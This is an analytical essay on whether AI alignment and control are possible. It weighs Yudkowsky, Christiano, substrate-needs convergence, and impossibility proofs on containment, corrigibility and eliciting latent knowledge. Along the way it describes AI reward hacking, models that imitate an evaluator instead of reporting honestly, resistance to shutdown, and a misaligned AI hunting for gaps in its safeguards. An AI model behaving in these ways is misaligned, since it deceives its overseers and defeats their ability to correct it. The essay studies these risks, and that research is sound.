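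People also have limited time. Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the most powerful developers all held back, they would only delay the danger unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped worldwide. He thinks the situation would be terrible even if people had one try and unlimited time, or a deadline and unlimited safe retries.

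He says he would accept a powerful AI that carried out some decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so his pessimism doesn't come from an unusually strict definition of safety.

In Yudkowsky's view, q depends heavily on which methods count. It is close to 1 if the list includes every method in the textbook, but very low if it includes only those that people will have discovered and made to work by the deadline. Postponing the deadline could therefore turn an infeasible world into a feasible one without any change in how AI works. Another thirty years of research before the first critical try might produce some of the textbook's methods, though there would still be no second try.

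The textbook is a metaphor, not evidence that such simple solutions exist. The history of neural networks shows that a mature field can find simple improvements to something that already partly works, but it is less clear that this carries over to a problem nobody has solved in any form. Remmelt Ellen, who thinks no solution exists, objects that confidence in solvability should come from formal reasoning about the problem, not from the word of a founder of the field.

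### Ellen and Landry on whether a system could stay safe

Ellen's own argument comes from the philosopher Forrest Landry, Ellen's mentor. They argue that even a superintelligence that started out safe would eventually kill everyone. They call the mechanism substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material a system is made of. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, an outside summary that Ellen helped edit, takes no position on whether the argument is true, although its author became less sceptical while working on it.

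The argument concerns machinery that can learn and can also maintain itself without people, including by running the mines, chemical plants and factories that make its parts. It has four steps:

1. Parts wear out, so the machinery has to keep making new ones. Its hardware and code form a population that changes over time.
2. Some changes happen to affect the surroundings in ways that help the changed parts to last or to spread. Those parts become more common. Nothing has to plan this, just as no dinosaur planned to grow feathers.
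3. Machines and people need different conditions. Making chips takes extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals, for example, and people can survive only within a narrow range of temperature, air and water.
4. The machinery can correct only those effects that it can detect and model, which are a tiny part of all the effects it has. Selection acts on all of them. Control therefore loses in the end, and the environment drifts toward what suits machines.

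Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. Ellen uses the parasite toxoplasma to show how something simple can redirect something far more capable. The parasite makes rats attracted to the smell of cats, and when a cat eats the rat, the parasite reproduces in the cat. The rat is much cleverer than the parasite but doesn't know what is happening.

Landry and Ellen's case is informal so far. Ellen says that Landry has worked through it in his own analytical notation, but she does not describe the result as a mathematical proof. Researchers were invited to the *Limits to Control Workshop* in Kentucky in June 2025 to treat the subject more formally. The reading list from the workshop's host, HΩ, listed a paper on control limits by Anders Sandberg and two colleagues as "forthcoming".

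One reply is that an aligned superintelligence without rivals would see that pursuing whatever its hardware favoured would kill people, and would choose to do something else. It could also design a successor with enough error correction to stay uncorrupted for as long as the universe lasted. Ellen answers that such a system isn't a single agent in the relevant sense, because selection acts on its parts regardless of what the whole decides. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) supports a similar doubt from experience with people and states, which hold together while they act against outside resistance and then fall back into internal conflict. That is a reason for caution, but people and states are a small sample of possible minds, and none of them could check its parts against a stored copy.

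Error correction can make errors in stored data very rare. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. With three independent copies and a majority vote, the chance of an error falls to about three in a trillion, and more copies lower it further. One commenter concludes that if copying is accurate enough, there will be no variation for selection to act on. But error correction protects only what is meant to stay the same. A machine that learns also changes itself on purpose, and if a change is bad, error correction will preserve it too. Ellen stresses this point and adds that each new layer of a system brings new kinds of error, which the checks on lower layers weren't designed to catch.

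Another critic compared the problem to human self-restraint, arguing that a society can resist temptation for a long time. Most Hindus in India, for example, have chosen not to eat cows for thousands of years, although the meat would be useful. Ellen replied that a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms, that cows and people need much the same environment, and that nearly every part of the machinery would have to show restraint, since a few exceptions that kept growing would be enough to kill everyone.

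The same critic then made what seems to be the most important objection, that whether a system can manage the side effects of its own parts seems to vary from case to case. Some minds in some worlds could do it and others could not. Ellen answered that, in any realistic world, selection works across a much larger range of effects than any system could control. That may be true, but a system doesn't need to control most of its effects to be safe. A thermostat keeps a room at a comfortable temperature without tracking individual molecules. Ellen recognises that the question is whether the possible control exceeds the necessary control. But Ellen argues at length about the limits of possible control without measuring how much is necessary, so the argument cannot show that control must fall short.

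The arguments that a safe superintelligence could exist don't address substrate-needs convergence, which is still a serious candidate for how a safe system might become unsafe. Whether this argument applies also depends on which methods count. It doesn't apply to a superintelligence that relies on people to make its chips and run its power stations. Ellen expects economic competition to remove people from those jobs, but that would be a failure to maintain a safe arrangement, which people might be able to prevent.

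### The argument that control is logically impossible

Rudnick makes a stronger claim than Ellen and Landry, arguing that there is no possible world in which humans control a superintelligence. The argument has ten steps, most of them routine. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human. To control it is to limit what it can do, and anyone who does that must be at least as intelligent as it is. A human who controlled one would therefore be at least as intelligent as something more intelligent than every human, which is a contradiction.

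The argument depends on the premise that only an equal or greater intelligence can limit a superintelligence. As a general rule about intelligence, this is false. Rudnick gives the counterexample of a brainless fungus that infects ants and makes them bite onto a leaf high above the ground, where the fungus can grow and spread its spores. Rudnick therefore restricts the premise to superintelligences and defends it by comparison with chess. Beating the program AlphaZero in a fair game requires being at least as good at chess, and controlling a superintelligence would be like playing against it in every domain at once. Rudnick admits that nobody really knows why something less intelligent could control an ant but not a superintelligence.

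The comparison also assumes that the two sides are already opponents. Developers choose much of what an AI is like before it becomes superintelligent, whereas AlphaZero's opponents have no say in its goal. Rudnick considers this objection. Developers could give a goal to an AI that was no smarter than they were, and the AI might keep that goal as it improved itself, because any change would look like a loss when judged by its current goal. For the same reason, in a well-known example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Rudnick also considers whether a superintelligence might simply agree to a limit that people asked for.

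Rudnick answers that neither case is "significant" control. Rudnick counts a limit as significant only if it wouldn't have existed without human intervention and it lasts as long as the AI does. An AI could withdraw its consent, and even a goal it didn't want to change could change by accident, for example if a cosmic ray flipped a bit in its memory. So nobody could know that the limit would last.

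This doesn't support the conclusion. To show that control is logically impossible, Rudnick would have to show that the limit fails in every possible world. The possibility of a cosmic ray strike shows only that it fails in some. In others, no cosmic ray ever hits the wrong bit and the AI keeps its original goal to the end. That leaves the claim that people could not be certain of lasting control, which is about verification and is much easier to believe.

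Control in Rudnick's sense isn't the same as safety either. A superintelligence that never wanted to act against its developers' basic intentions would be safe even if nobody could stop it. A sound version of the argument would therefore count against methods that try to contain a hostile superintelligence, but not against those that try to produce a friendly one.

### Would the answer depend on facts about our world?

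Ellen, Landry and Yudkowsky base their conclusions on empirical facts, such as what chips need and how quickly rivals catch up. Christiano has suggested that some of the answer might not depend on such facts. Discussing his research method, he said that egregious misalignment seems to him an extreme and rather strange way for an AI to fail, and that people should be able to avoid it however the empirical facts turn out. If code he had written were searching for clever ways to kill him, he would feel he had made an avoidable mistake. That intuition doesn't seem to depend on any particular discovery about neural networks, so he finds it plausible that whether alignment is solvable doesn't either.

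One critic in the discussion objected that the failure Christiano calls strange is the default result of optimising for almost anything. Another commenter defended Christiano's description by noting that most possible bridge designs fall down, yet anyone who bet on real bridges staying up would keep winning. The critic answered that this comparison relies on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that stays up, and that nobody can yet do the equivalent for AI. A different critic found it unhelpful to call the failure preventable, because an amateur's death while trying to tame a lion is also preventable in the sense that an elite circus trainer would have succeeded. Christiano replied that the claim wasn't trivial, unless it meant only that people could avoid running the AI. He also distinguished the AI case from bridges, saying that if someone asked for a bridge that would stand up in the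 worst possible conditions, he would first ask why that should be possible.

The critic who had brought up the lion then asked whether he meant that there is no possible world, whatever its laws of physics, where people could build a very capable AI that turned against them but had no way to build it safely. On that reading, no facts could make alignment unsolvable. The opposite view, that alignment is unsolvable whatever the facts are, would also make its solvability independent of the facts.

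If solvability didn't vary with the facts, either all worlds would be feasible or none would be, so the true value of q would be either 1 or 0. If all were feasible, the relative standard would be the same as the absolute one, and if none were, every method would meet the relative standard.

A person could still reasonably put q at 0.7, much as a mathematician can be 70% confident in an unproved conjecture that is either necessarily true or necessarily false. The 30 infeasible worlds out of 100 would then be descriptions that people had not yet ruled out, rather than places with unlucky physics, and "our world is infeasible" would mean that a safe method had never been possible anywhere. Evidence would come mainly from reasoning. Experiments on neural networks would provide only clues, as checking many examples can make a conjecture more believable.

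Christiano bases his estimate that a solution is possible on what he calls a "soup of optimistic intuitions", and says it would be crazy to be confident because of them. His suggestion is most plausible for the claim that no safe superintelligence could exist, which might well be true or false regardless of the laws of physics. It is much less plausible for claims that involve a deadline or a competitor, because how long researchers have, how many companies are close behind and how much extra a safe system costs are all facts about our world, and people can change some of them.

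## What do the impossibility proofs show?

Several papers offer proofs that nothing can meet a stated requirement under stated assumptions. Their conclusions sound like proof that every available method fails, which would settle the matter because q would then be 0. But the requirement is usually some kind of guarantee, such as a checker that is never wrong or training that is certain to produce an honest AI, and a world where nobody can have such a guarantee may still be feasible.

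### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The oldest of these results concern ordinary computer programs. Some programs stop and others run forever, and it can be hard to tell which. Suppose a program checks each even number from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says that no such number exists, so the program will stop only if the conjecture is false. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops.

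In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a second program, Contrary, that runs the checker on Contrary's own code, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the checker cannot exist. A yes-or-no problem is called undecidable if no program can answer every case of it correctly in a finite time.

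Rice's theorem extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. Any non-trivial property of a program's behaviour is undecidable, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others don't. One example is whether a program ever prints the number 7. If we remove a program's printing instructions and add an instruction at the end to print 7, the new program prints 7 exactly when the original stops, so a perfect checker for printing 7 would also solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it is under 1,000 characters long, which anyone can check.

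### Can a computer check every program for harm?

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They call a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever its program would harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would have to determine whether any given program, with any given input, will harm people.

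Alfonseca and colleagues' proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes another program T and an input I. It first runs T on I in isolation, so this step can't affect the outside world. If T stops, HaltHarm carries out an instruction that harms people. HaltHarm is harmful only if T stops, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem. They also assume that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run. They conclude that no program can solve the containment problem.

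The proof seems correct, but its requirement is very demanding. The checker must handle every possible program and never make a mistake in either direction. The theorem does not apply to a checker that is allowed to be overcautious. The simplest such checker blocks everything, which is safe but useless. A better one would allow only programs that come with a proof of harmlessness, which a computer can check, but it would also block harmless programs for which nobody has found a proof. Hutter's variant of Levin's search filters programs in a similar way.

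A limit on checking every program also doesn't prevent people from proving something about one program. Suppose that an unknown program, perhaps one that nobody can analyse, chooses the speed of a delivery robot. Its developers could put it inside this one:

```
to choose a speed:
    run the unknown program for at most 1,000,000 steps
    if it has produced a whole number from 0 to 30:
        use that number
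    otherwise:
        use 0
```

A short proof shows that the speed is always between 0 and 30. The unknown program can't run for more than a million steps, so the outer program always reaches the test. If the number passes the test, it is in the range, and if it fails, the speed is 0, which is also in the range. The proof holds for every unknown program, including Contrary.

Alfonseca and colleagues reject the idea of restricting attention to programs that people can verify. They argue that a superintelligence would need a general-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input to solve the problems people want it to solve, such as epidemics and poverty. The point about programming languages is weak, because people can write the speed program in any general-purpose language and the proof still works. The point about the world is stronger, because "does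 not harm people" is much harder to define than "between 0 and 30", and a robot that obeys the speed rule can still cause harm by stopping suddenly in front of a lorry. But the theorem doesn't depend on this difficulty, because it assumes that harm is a single recognisable instruction.

Busy beavers, which are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping, also illustrate the difficulty. As of 2016, the best known program with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is undecidable, but people still solved these cases one at a time. Larger cases get harder very quickly, though. By 2010, a researcher had found a six-state program that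 writes more than 10^18,267 symbols before it stops.

The containment theorem is very weak evidence about q. It applies equally to text editors, since no program can check every possible text editor for harmful behaviour, yet many are harmless. The theorem bears on only one of the five senses of "impossible", that nobody could verify safety, and it shows only that no single procedure could verify the safety of every system.

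### Guarantees that developers build in

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the undecidability result but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They assume that a judge already exists, a program that decides from an AI's input and output whether the output is acceptable. Even with this judge, no verifier could tell for every AI whether all its outputs would satisfy the judge, because someone could build an AI that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts, as Contrary does.

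One reply to the proofs is that real computers have limited memory, so the halting problem doesn't strictly apply to them. Melo and colleagues answer that checking every program on one computer would take a much bigger computer, checking every program on the bigger computer would take an even bigger one, and so on.

Their solution is to start with components proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways proved to preserve alignment. Every system built this way is aligned, and there are infinitely many of them. A simple case is an ordinary neural network, which does a fixed amount of calculation for each input and so always stops. In principle, developers could test it on every input, but this is hopeless in practice because there are about 10^236 possible black-and-white images of just 28 by 28 pixels. They could instead run the judge on each output and replace any that it rejects with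 a harmless default, as the speed program does.

Loops can break this guarantee. An AI agent runs a network repeatedly, feeding each result into the next step, and may never finish. If the judge only examines finished outputs, it might have nothing to examine. Melo and colleagues therefore want developers to build systems that always reach a final state within a fixed number of steps. They point out that this would let a computer check whether a system is aligned, perhaps very slowly, but wouldn't itself make the system aligned.

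Melo and colleagues' argument shows that some provably aligned systems exist, but this is almost trivial, because a system that always gives the harmless default is one of them. The argument doesn't show that any of them is a superintelligence. It also depends mostly on the judge, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. A judge that looks at one output at a time might approve each step of a harmful plan, and a judge that could recognise such plans might have to be about as capable as the AI.

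Another way to avoid undecidability is to ask only about a limited period. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it and shut it down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that corrigibility, like harm, is undecidable: no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate it. Nayebi sees three practical responses: restrict agents to kinds that people can check, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. Nayebi doubts that developers will accept the restriction, and so looks for a check that covers a fixed number of steps.

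With such a limit, the halting problem no longer applies, because a checker can run the agent for that long and watch for violations. If the agent behaves partly at random, the checker can run it repeatedly. When each run has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation, 3,000 runs have about a 95% chance of revealing one.

Nayebi goes further and states that a fast randomised check can decide whether the chance of a violation is exactly zero, which seems too strong as a general claim. An agent could toss 100 coins, treat the result as an attempted solution to a hard puzzle, and misbehave only if the solution is correct. The chance of misbehaviour is then zero only if the puzzle has no solution, and most computer scientists think that no fast procedure can determine this for every puzzle. A check that covers a limited period would also miss an agent that waits until the period is over to misbehave.

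### The cost of aligning AI to all human values

Some results concern how much work alignment would take. In Nayebi (2026), *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, alignment is a problem of reaching agreement. A group of N agents, including both people and AIs, has M objectives. The agents begin with different beliefs and exchange messages until their estimates for each objective differ by no more than a small amount ε, apart from a small chance of failure. The main theorem is that, for some objectives and starting beliefs, every possible way of communicating needs a number of bits at least proportional to

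M × N² × log(1/ε)

The formula multiplies the number of objectives by roughly the number of pairs of agents and by the number of bits needed to state an estimate precisely enough. The theorem holds even if the agents reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power and communicate without errors, so real people and AIs could hardly do better in these cases.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. Nayebi's 2025 conference talk, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, gives the example of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

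The theorem supports this conclusion less well than it might seem to. With 10 agents and estimates accurate to one part in a thousand, which takes about 10 bits, the formula gives 5,000 bits for five objectives and a billion bits, or about 125 megabytes, for a million. These figures leave out a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify, but the number of bits grows only in proportion to the number of objectives. It becomes impractically large if there are as many objectives as there are possible states of the world, or if there are a great many agents. For all eight billion people, the formula gives about 6 × 10^20 bits for a single objective. That is a serious obstacle to having everyone agree directly with everyone else, though people might settle for agreement among representatives.

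Nayebi also proves that agreement is possible and gives a procedure for reaching it. For perfect reasoners, the number of messages grows fairly slowly. For agents with limited computing power, the procedure could be far too slow to be practical. In one example, two agents with a single objective and very loose standards of agreement could need more calculations than there are atoms in the universe. But that figure is an upper limit for this procedure, and a better one might need far fewer calculations.

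A separate theorem does show that a whole class of procedures is slow. Agents that learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling may need an enormous number of samples to notice a disagreement about a very rare situation. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what people wanted, is inevitable when there are many possible situations. But the theorem shows only that random sampling can miss rare dangers, and whether an AI would exploit them depends on how it behaves. Nayebi's practical advice, to concentrate testing on the situations that matter most for safety, seems sensible either way.

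These results are closest to the senses of "impossible" that involve time and competition, since they show that some kinds of alignment would take a very large amount of resources. They also set a much higher standard than an alignment method has to meet, because a method only has to satisfy developers' basic intentions, which are far fewer than all human values.

### A small set of values as a way round

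Nayebi accepts this and recommends a short list of values that people could agree on. *Core Safety Values* proposes one for corrigibility, with five goals in order of priority:

1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
5. Do the task.

Nayebi first proves that no single reward signal can secure corrigibility in every environment of a certain kind, such as those where an agent can tamper with its own reward. Keeping the goals separate and giving the higher-priority ones enough weight avoids the problem. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. The first goal scores 1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it, so waiting is worth 14 points more. The second goal doesn't favour acting, because waiting leaves the off switch working. Lying can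 change the total by at most 8, closing off options by 3, and the task by 2. These add up to 13, so the agent can't gain enough by acting without approval to make up for the 14 points it loses.

This is a possibility proof, but for a very simple game in which the agent decides once whether to act, wait or switch itself off. Nayebi also shows that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good if its human supervisor fails to switch it off when they should.

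Nayebi extends the theorem to a series of decisions, and to agents that have learned the five goals with small errors. The conditions for this version are hard to meet because they restrict the discount factor γ, which is how much the agent values something one step ahead compared with the same thing now. The safety margin for the fourth goal, which is no larger than that goal's weight, must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights. That sum is more than four times the fourth weight, because the three goals above it weigh more. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, and γ must be less than 1/9. Such an agent values something ten steps ahead at less than a three-billionth of its present value. Worries about superintelligence are mostly about systems that make long-term plans, which this agent would hardly do.

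The third goal also depends on an unsolved problem. To train an AI to tell the truth, developers need a way to reward true answers, including ones they can't check.

### Does *The Alignment Trap* find a contradiction?

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes a much stronger claim than Nayebi, that perfect AI safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao calls the main argument the Enumeration Paradox:

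1. People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for complex behaviour.
2. A safe AI has to follow safety rules that nobody can specify in full.
3. A machine learning system learns a rule from comprehensive examples of it.
4. Producing comprehensive examples requires complete knowledge of the rule, which people have already admitted they lack.

The argument's weak point is the word "comprehensive". Machine learning is useful because a system can often learn from incomplete examples and handle new cases correctly. Nobody can write down complete rules for recognising a cat, and nobody has a complete set of cat pictures, but neural networks recognise cats very well. If the argument worked, it would show that they can't. Examples alone still don't guarantee correct behaviour in every new case, which is an important limitation but not a contradiction.

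Yao supports the paradox with several theorems. The most solid one is about how hard it is to check the safety of an AI that responds to inputs of m bits. For any logical formula with m variables, one can build an AI that treats its input as values for those variables, then acts safely if the formula is true and unsafely if it is false. This AI is always safe only if the formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true for every combination of values. A fast checker that worked for every AI could therefore also identify tautologies quickly, and most computer scientists think no fast method for that exists. Like the halting problem, this result limits only checkers that must work for every system, so it doesn't prevent developers from building an AI that is easy to check.

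Yao argues that the result also matters when people can tolerate a few errors, and that an error rate of one in a billion is well within the range where checking is infeasible for any sufficiently complex system. But the proof covers only error rates below 1 in 2^m, where m is the input length in bits, and this threshold shrinks as the system gets more complex. With 30-bit inputs, the threshold is about one in a billion, and a computer could test every input. With 100-bit inputs, it is about one in 10^30. An error rate of one in a billion is far above that, and about three billion random tests would probably reveal it. Those tests would have to resemble real use, which is a serious difficulty but not the one the theorem describes.

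Another of Yao's theorems is that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible settings of a neural network, which roughly means that a random choice would have no chance of finding one. Yao's proof relies on the claim that an arbitrarily small change to any safe network can make it unsafe. But this is true only of networks exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Yao also states in the proof that the safety margin changes continuously, so a network with some margin to spare stays safe under small enough changes. Yao's own experiment is evidence against the theorem too, since 0.372% of 50,000 random policies (about 186) had less than a 1% chance of causing a hazard. Such policies are rare, but training searches much more effectively than random choice.

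Yao then extends the claim from perfect safety to safety with a small error rate, but the proof wrongly treats the systems that meet a looser error limit as a subset of those that meet a stricter one. The systems that meet the stricter limit are in fact the subset, so even if there are none, some systems may still meet the looser limit.

According to the theorem most relevant to the relative standard, for any list of alignment techniques, there is an AI that none of them can align. If the theorem were sound, it would be something like a proven universal objection. Yao constructs an AI that consults each technique and does the opposite of what that technique would do. But a technique can change the AI it is given. A technique that replaced every AI with a program that always gives a safe answer would succeed even on Yao's AI, because none of the original AI would remain. Such a technique is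 useless, but a theorem about all techniques has to cover it.

Yao developed the proofs with help from language models and reported that a computer check of the main theorems was in progress. Such a check would probably catch the reversed relationship, but it wouldn't show whether the assumptions are realistic. Another of the theorems, for example, assumes that only one possible behaviour is safe.

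### Training that can't tell honesty from imitation

The result most directly relevant to current alignment research concerns eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it knows when people can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the difficulty that Christiano, Cotra and Xu described with the SmartVault example into a theorem.

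Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The variables are facts about the world, the AI's decisions, and the scores it gets in training. An arrow into a decision means the AI has that information when it decides. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI may be able to work out whether the sun was shining. The developers have no record of sunshine, so they can't reward correct answers about it, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

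In the proofs, an AI is honest if it gives the answer it considers most likely to be true. It is robustly capable if it makes the best decisions for its goal however circumstances change. A training strategy must be certain to produce an AI with both qualities.

If the people or systems that evaluate the AI make mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, a bad outcome is certain. The highest-scoring answer is whatever the evaluator believes, so every robustly capable AI learns to give that answer. Friedl and colleagues call this an evaluation simulator, a more general version of the human simulator in the SmartVault case.

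The main theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of computer code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. An AI could learn to say whether the code is correct, or it could learn to say what the engineer would think. Both goals lead to the same answers in training, but to different answers when code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training strategy doesn't favor some robustly capable AIs over others, it may produce one that says what the engineer would think.

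A strategy is indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, training could produce either. It follows almost immediately that training could produce the wrong one, so this result is less surprising than it first seems. The theorem's substantive claim is that perfect feedback on the training cases isn't enough to remove the indifference.

The paper's abstract contains the stronger claim that no strategy whose feedback depends only on the AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI. This claim requires the extra assumption that all such strategies are indifferent. But real training methods find some solutions more easily than others, even when the solutions score equally well. If developers knew that their method always found the honest AI first, the theorem would not apply to it, even though its feedback depended only on behaviour.

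A strategy could also escape the theorem by using information from inside the AI. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal calculations represent. That would help only if developers could tell honesty from imitation in those calculations. Adding honestly labelled cases of tampering, as the builder did with the vault, would probably only postpone the difficulty, because the theorem would apply again to the improved evaluator. It also isn't enough for a strategy to stop being indifferent, because a strategy that always produced the imitator wouldn't be indifferent either.

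The theorem makes ELK look easier in one respect, because it assumes that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, which they don't in the SmartVault case.

The word "may" in the theorem matters most for q. An honest AI and an imitator would both do perfectly in training, so training could produce either. A developer who used an indifferent strategy might get an honest AI and be unable to confirm it. The theorem therefore belongs with the results about verification, but developers might really use an indifferent strategy, whereas nobody needs a checker for every possible program.

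### Yampolskiy and the demand for complete safety

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has helped to compile many impossibility results about AI, concludes that the control problem is unsolvable. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that people can't fully control advanced AI. The case is partly about who has the burden of proof and partly about what control would mean. Under explicit control, an AI carries out orders literally. If someone orders such an AI to disobey, obeying the order means disobeying, and disobeying it means obeying. Either way, the person doesn't have complete control.

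This shows that complete control in that sense is impossible, but the reason has little to do with AI. A loyal human assistant couldn't carry out the order either, and nobody would be in danger as a result. As with Rudnick's argument, "control" here means something much stronger than safety.

Even taken together, proofs that nobody can check every program, agree on every value or be certain of honest training don't prove that every method fails. But they give good reason to expect that developers of a superintelligence will have to act without certainty. Concluding from this that alignment is "unsolvable" requires assuming that a system must be 100% safe to be safe enough.

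People routinely use software that nobody has proved safe. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't indirectly cause a nuclear missile launch, yet people use their phones anyway. They add that it isn't obvious whether the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and that computability theory doesn't resolve the question.

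Yao calculates that an AI making 1,000 decisions a second, with an error rate of one in a billion, will make an error about every 11.6 days, or about 31 a year. Yao counts each of these as a catastrophic failure. But the paper defines an error as any output that does some harm, and a catastrophe as an error whose harm exceeds a critical level. An AI could therefore make 31 minor errors a year, such as giving someone slightly bad advice, without causing a catastrophe.

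A better version of the argument would start from the chance of catastrophe itself. If the risk is 1% a year and never falls, a catastrophe has about a 63% chance of happening within a century and becomes nearly certain over a long enough time. But if the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total never reaches 2%. So a small risk makes catastrophe inevitable only if it doesn't shrink fast enough. That depends on whether people and their AI systems get better at safety over time, which none of these theorems covers.

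The case for demanding near-perfect safety is strongest for an AI that looks for gaps in its own safeguards. Yao argues that a highly capable AI with the wrong goals would search for the one input in a billion that triggers a failure, which a bug in a phone app doesn't do. In that case, a failure rate measured on random inputs would badly understate the danger. Yao assumes, however, that the AI already has the wrong goals, so this argument, like Rudnick's, is mainly an objection to methods of containment.

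## What do failed searches and oversight experiments reveal?

The impossibility proofs leave q open, so estimates of it must rest on evidence short of proof. Researchers have searched for alignment methods without finding one that satisfies them, and have run experiments on how well people and weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones. An observation is evidence about q only if its probability differs between feasible and infeasible worlds. If researchers would probably have failed so far whether or not a safe method exists, their failure is weak evidence that none does.

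### How much a failed search lowers q

Suppose again that q is 0.7, and that a research programme has a 40% chance of finding a safe method if one exists. Out of 100 equally likely worlds, a safe method exists in 70, and the programme finds one in 28 of those. It fails in the other 42 and in all 30 worlds where no safe method exists. If the programme fails, 72 worlds remain possible, and a safe method exists in 42 of them, so q falls to 42/72, or about 0.58.

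In general, if s is the chance of success when a safe method exists, failure changes q to q(1 − s) / (1 − qs). Starting from q = 0.7:

| Chance of success if a safe method exists (s) | q after the search fails |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.68 |
| 40% | 0.58 |
| 80% | 0.32 |
| 95% | 0.10 |

A small search barely matters. Someone who spends a weekend on alignment without solving it has learned almost nothing about whether anyone could.

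How much several failures lower q depends on how independent they are. If five programmes each had an independent 40% chance of success and all failed, q would fall to about 0.15. But if all five tried the same ideas, q would stay near 0.58, because the other four failures would have been predictable from the first.

A failed search is stronger evidence against feasibility when the only methods that count are those people could find by a deadline. Suppose that in each of the 70 feasible worlds, people working as hard as they can will find a safe method before the deadline, and are equally likely to find it at any time until then. If they have found nothing after half the time, 35 of those worlds are ruled out, and q is 35/65, or about 0.54. If they have still found nothing after nine tenths of the time, q is 7/37, or about 0.19. Someone who counts every method that people could find with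 unlimited time would have much less reason to change their mind.

Researchers might also discover why no method works. Suppose they have a 40% chance of finding a convincing explanation in an infeasible world. If they find neither a method nor an explanation, 42 feasible worlds and 18 infeasible ones remain, and q is 42/60, which is 0.7 again. Christiano reasons similarly in *My research methodology*. He expects most theoretical problems to end in either a solution or a clear reason why there isn't one, so he is somewhat encouraged that he has not yet seen a good reason why alignment would be impossible. How much encouragement is justified depends on whether such a reason would be as easy to find as a method, which nobody knows.

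### Two forecasts and what came of them

In 2021, Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that seems to have no plausible failure story. He set no deadline, so the forecast can't strictly have failed yet. He also thought failure at least as likely as success, so five years without such a strategy shouldn't surprise anyone who agreed with him. In the same post, he gave perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter.

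In their report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least to understanding what made it difficult. At the start of that year, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explained that for every training strategy its researchers had thought of, they could describe a case where the model would give clearly bad answers despite knowing better. ARC offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for new strategies.

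The contest drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had listed so far, but it didn't have to solve the problem. ARC published new counterexamples to the main families of proposals along with the results.

In one of the winning ideas, a robber raises a screen in front of the SmartVault's camera that shows a film of the undisturbed room. The robber raises it faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and the footage looks normal. An honest reporter would give nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because nearly the same thing happened, but a reporter that imitates human judgement would switch from reporting a theft to reporting that all is well. Developers could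 therefore penalise reporters whose answers change sharply when the world has hardly changed.

The difficulty is measuring how much the world has changed. Changes in the predictor's internal calculations are the obvious measure, but they could mislead if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence but can reverse its meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then change sharply after tiny internal changes, and the penalty could favour the imitator.

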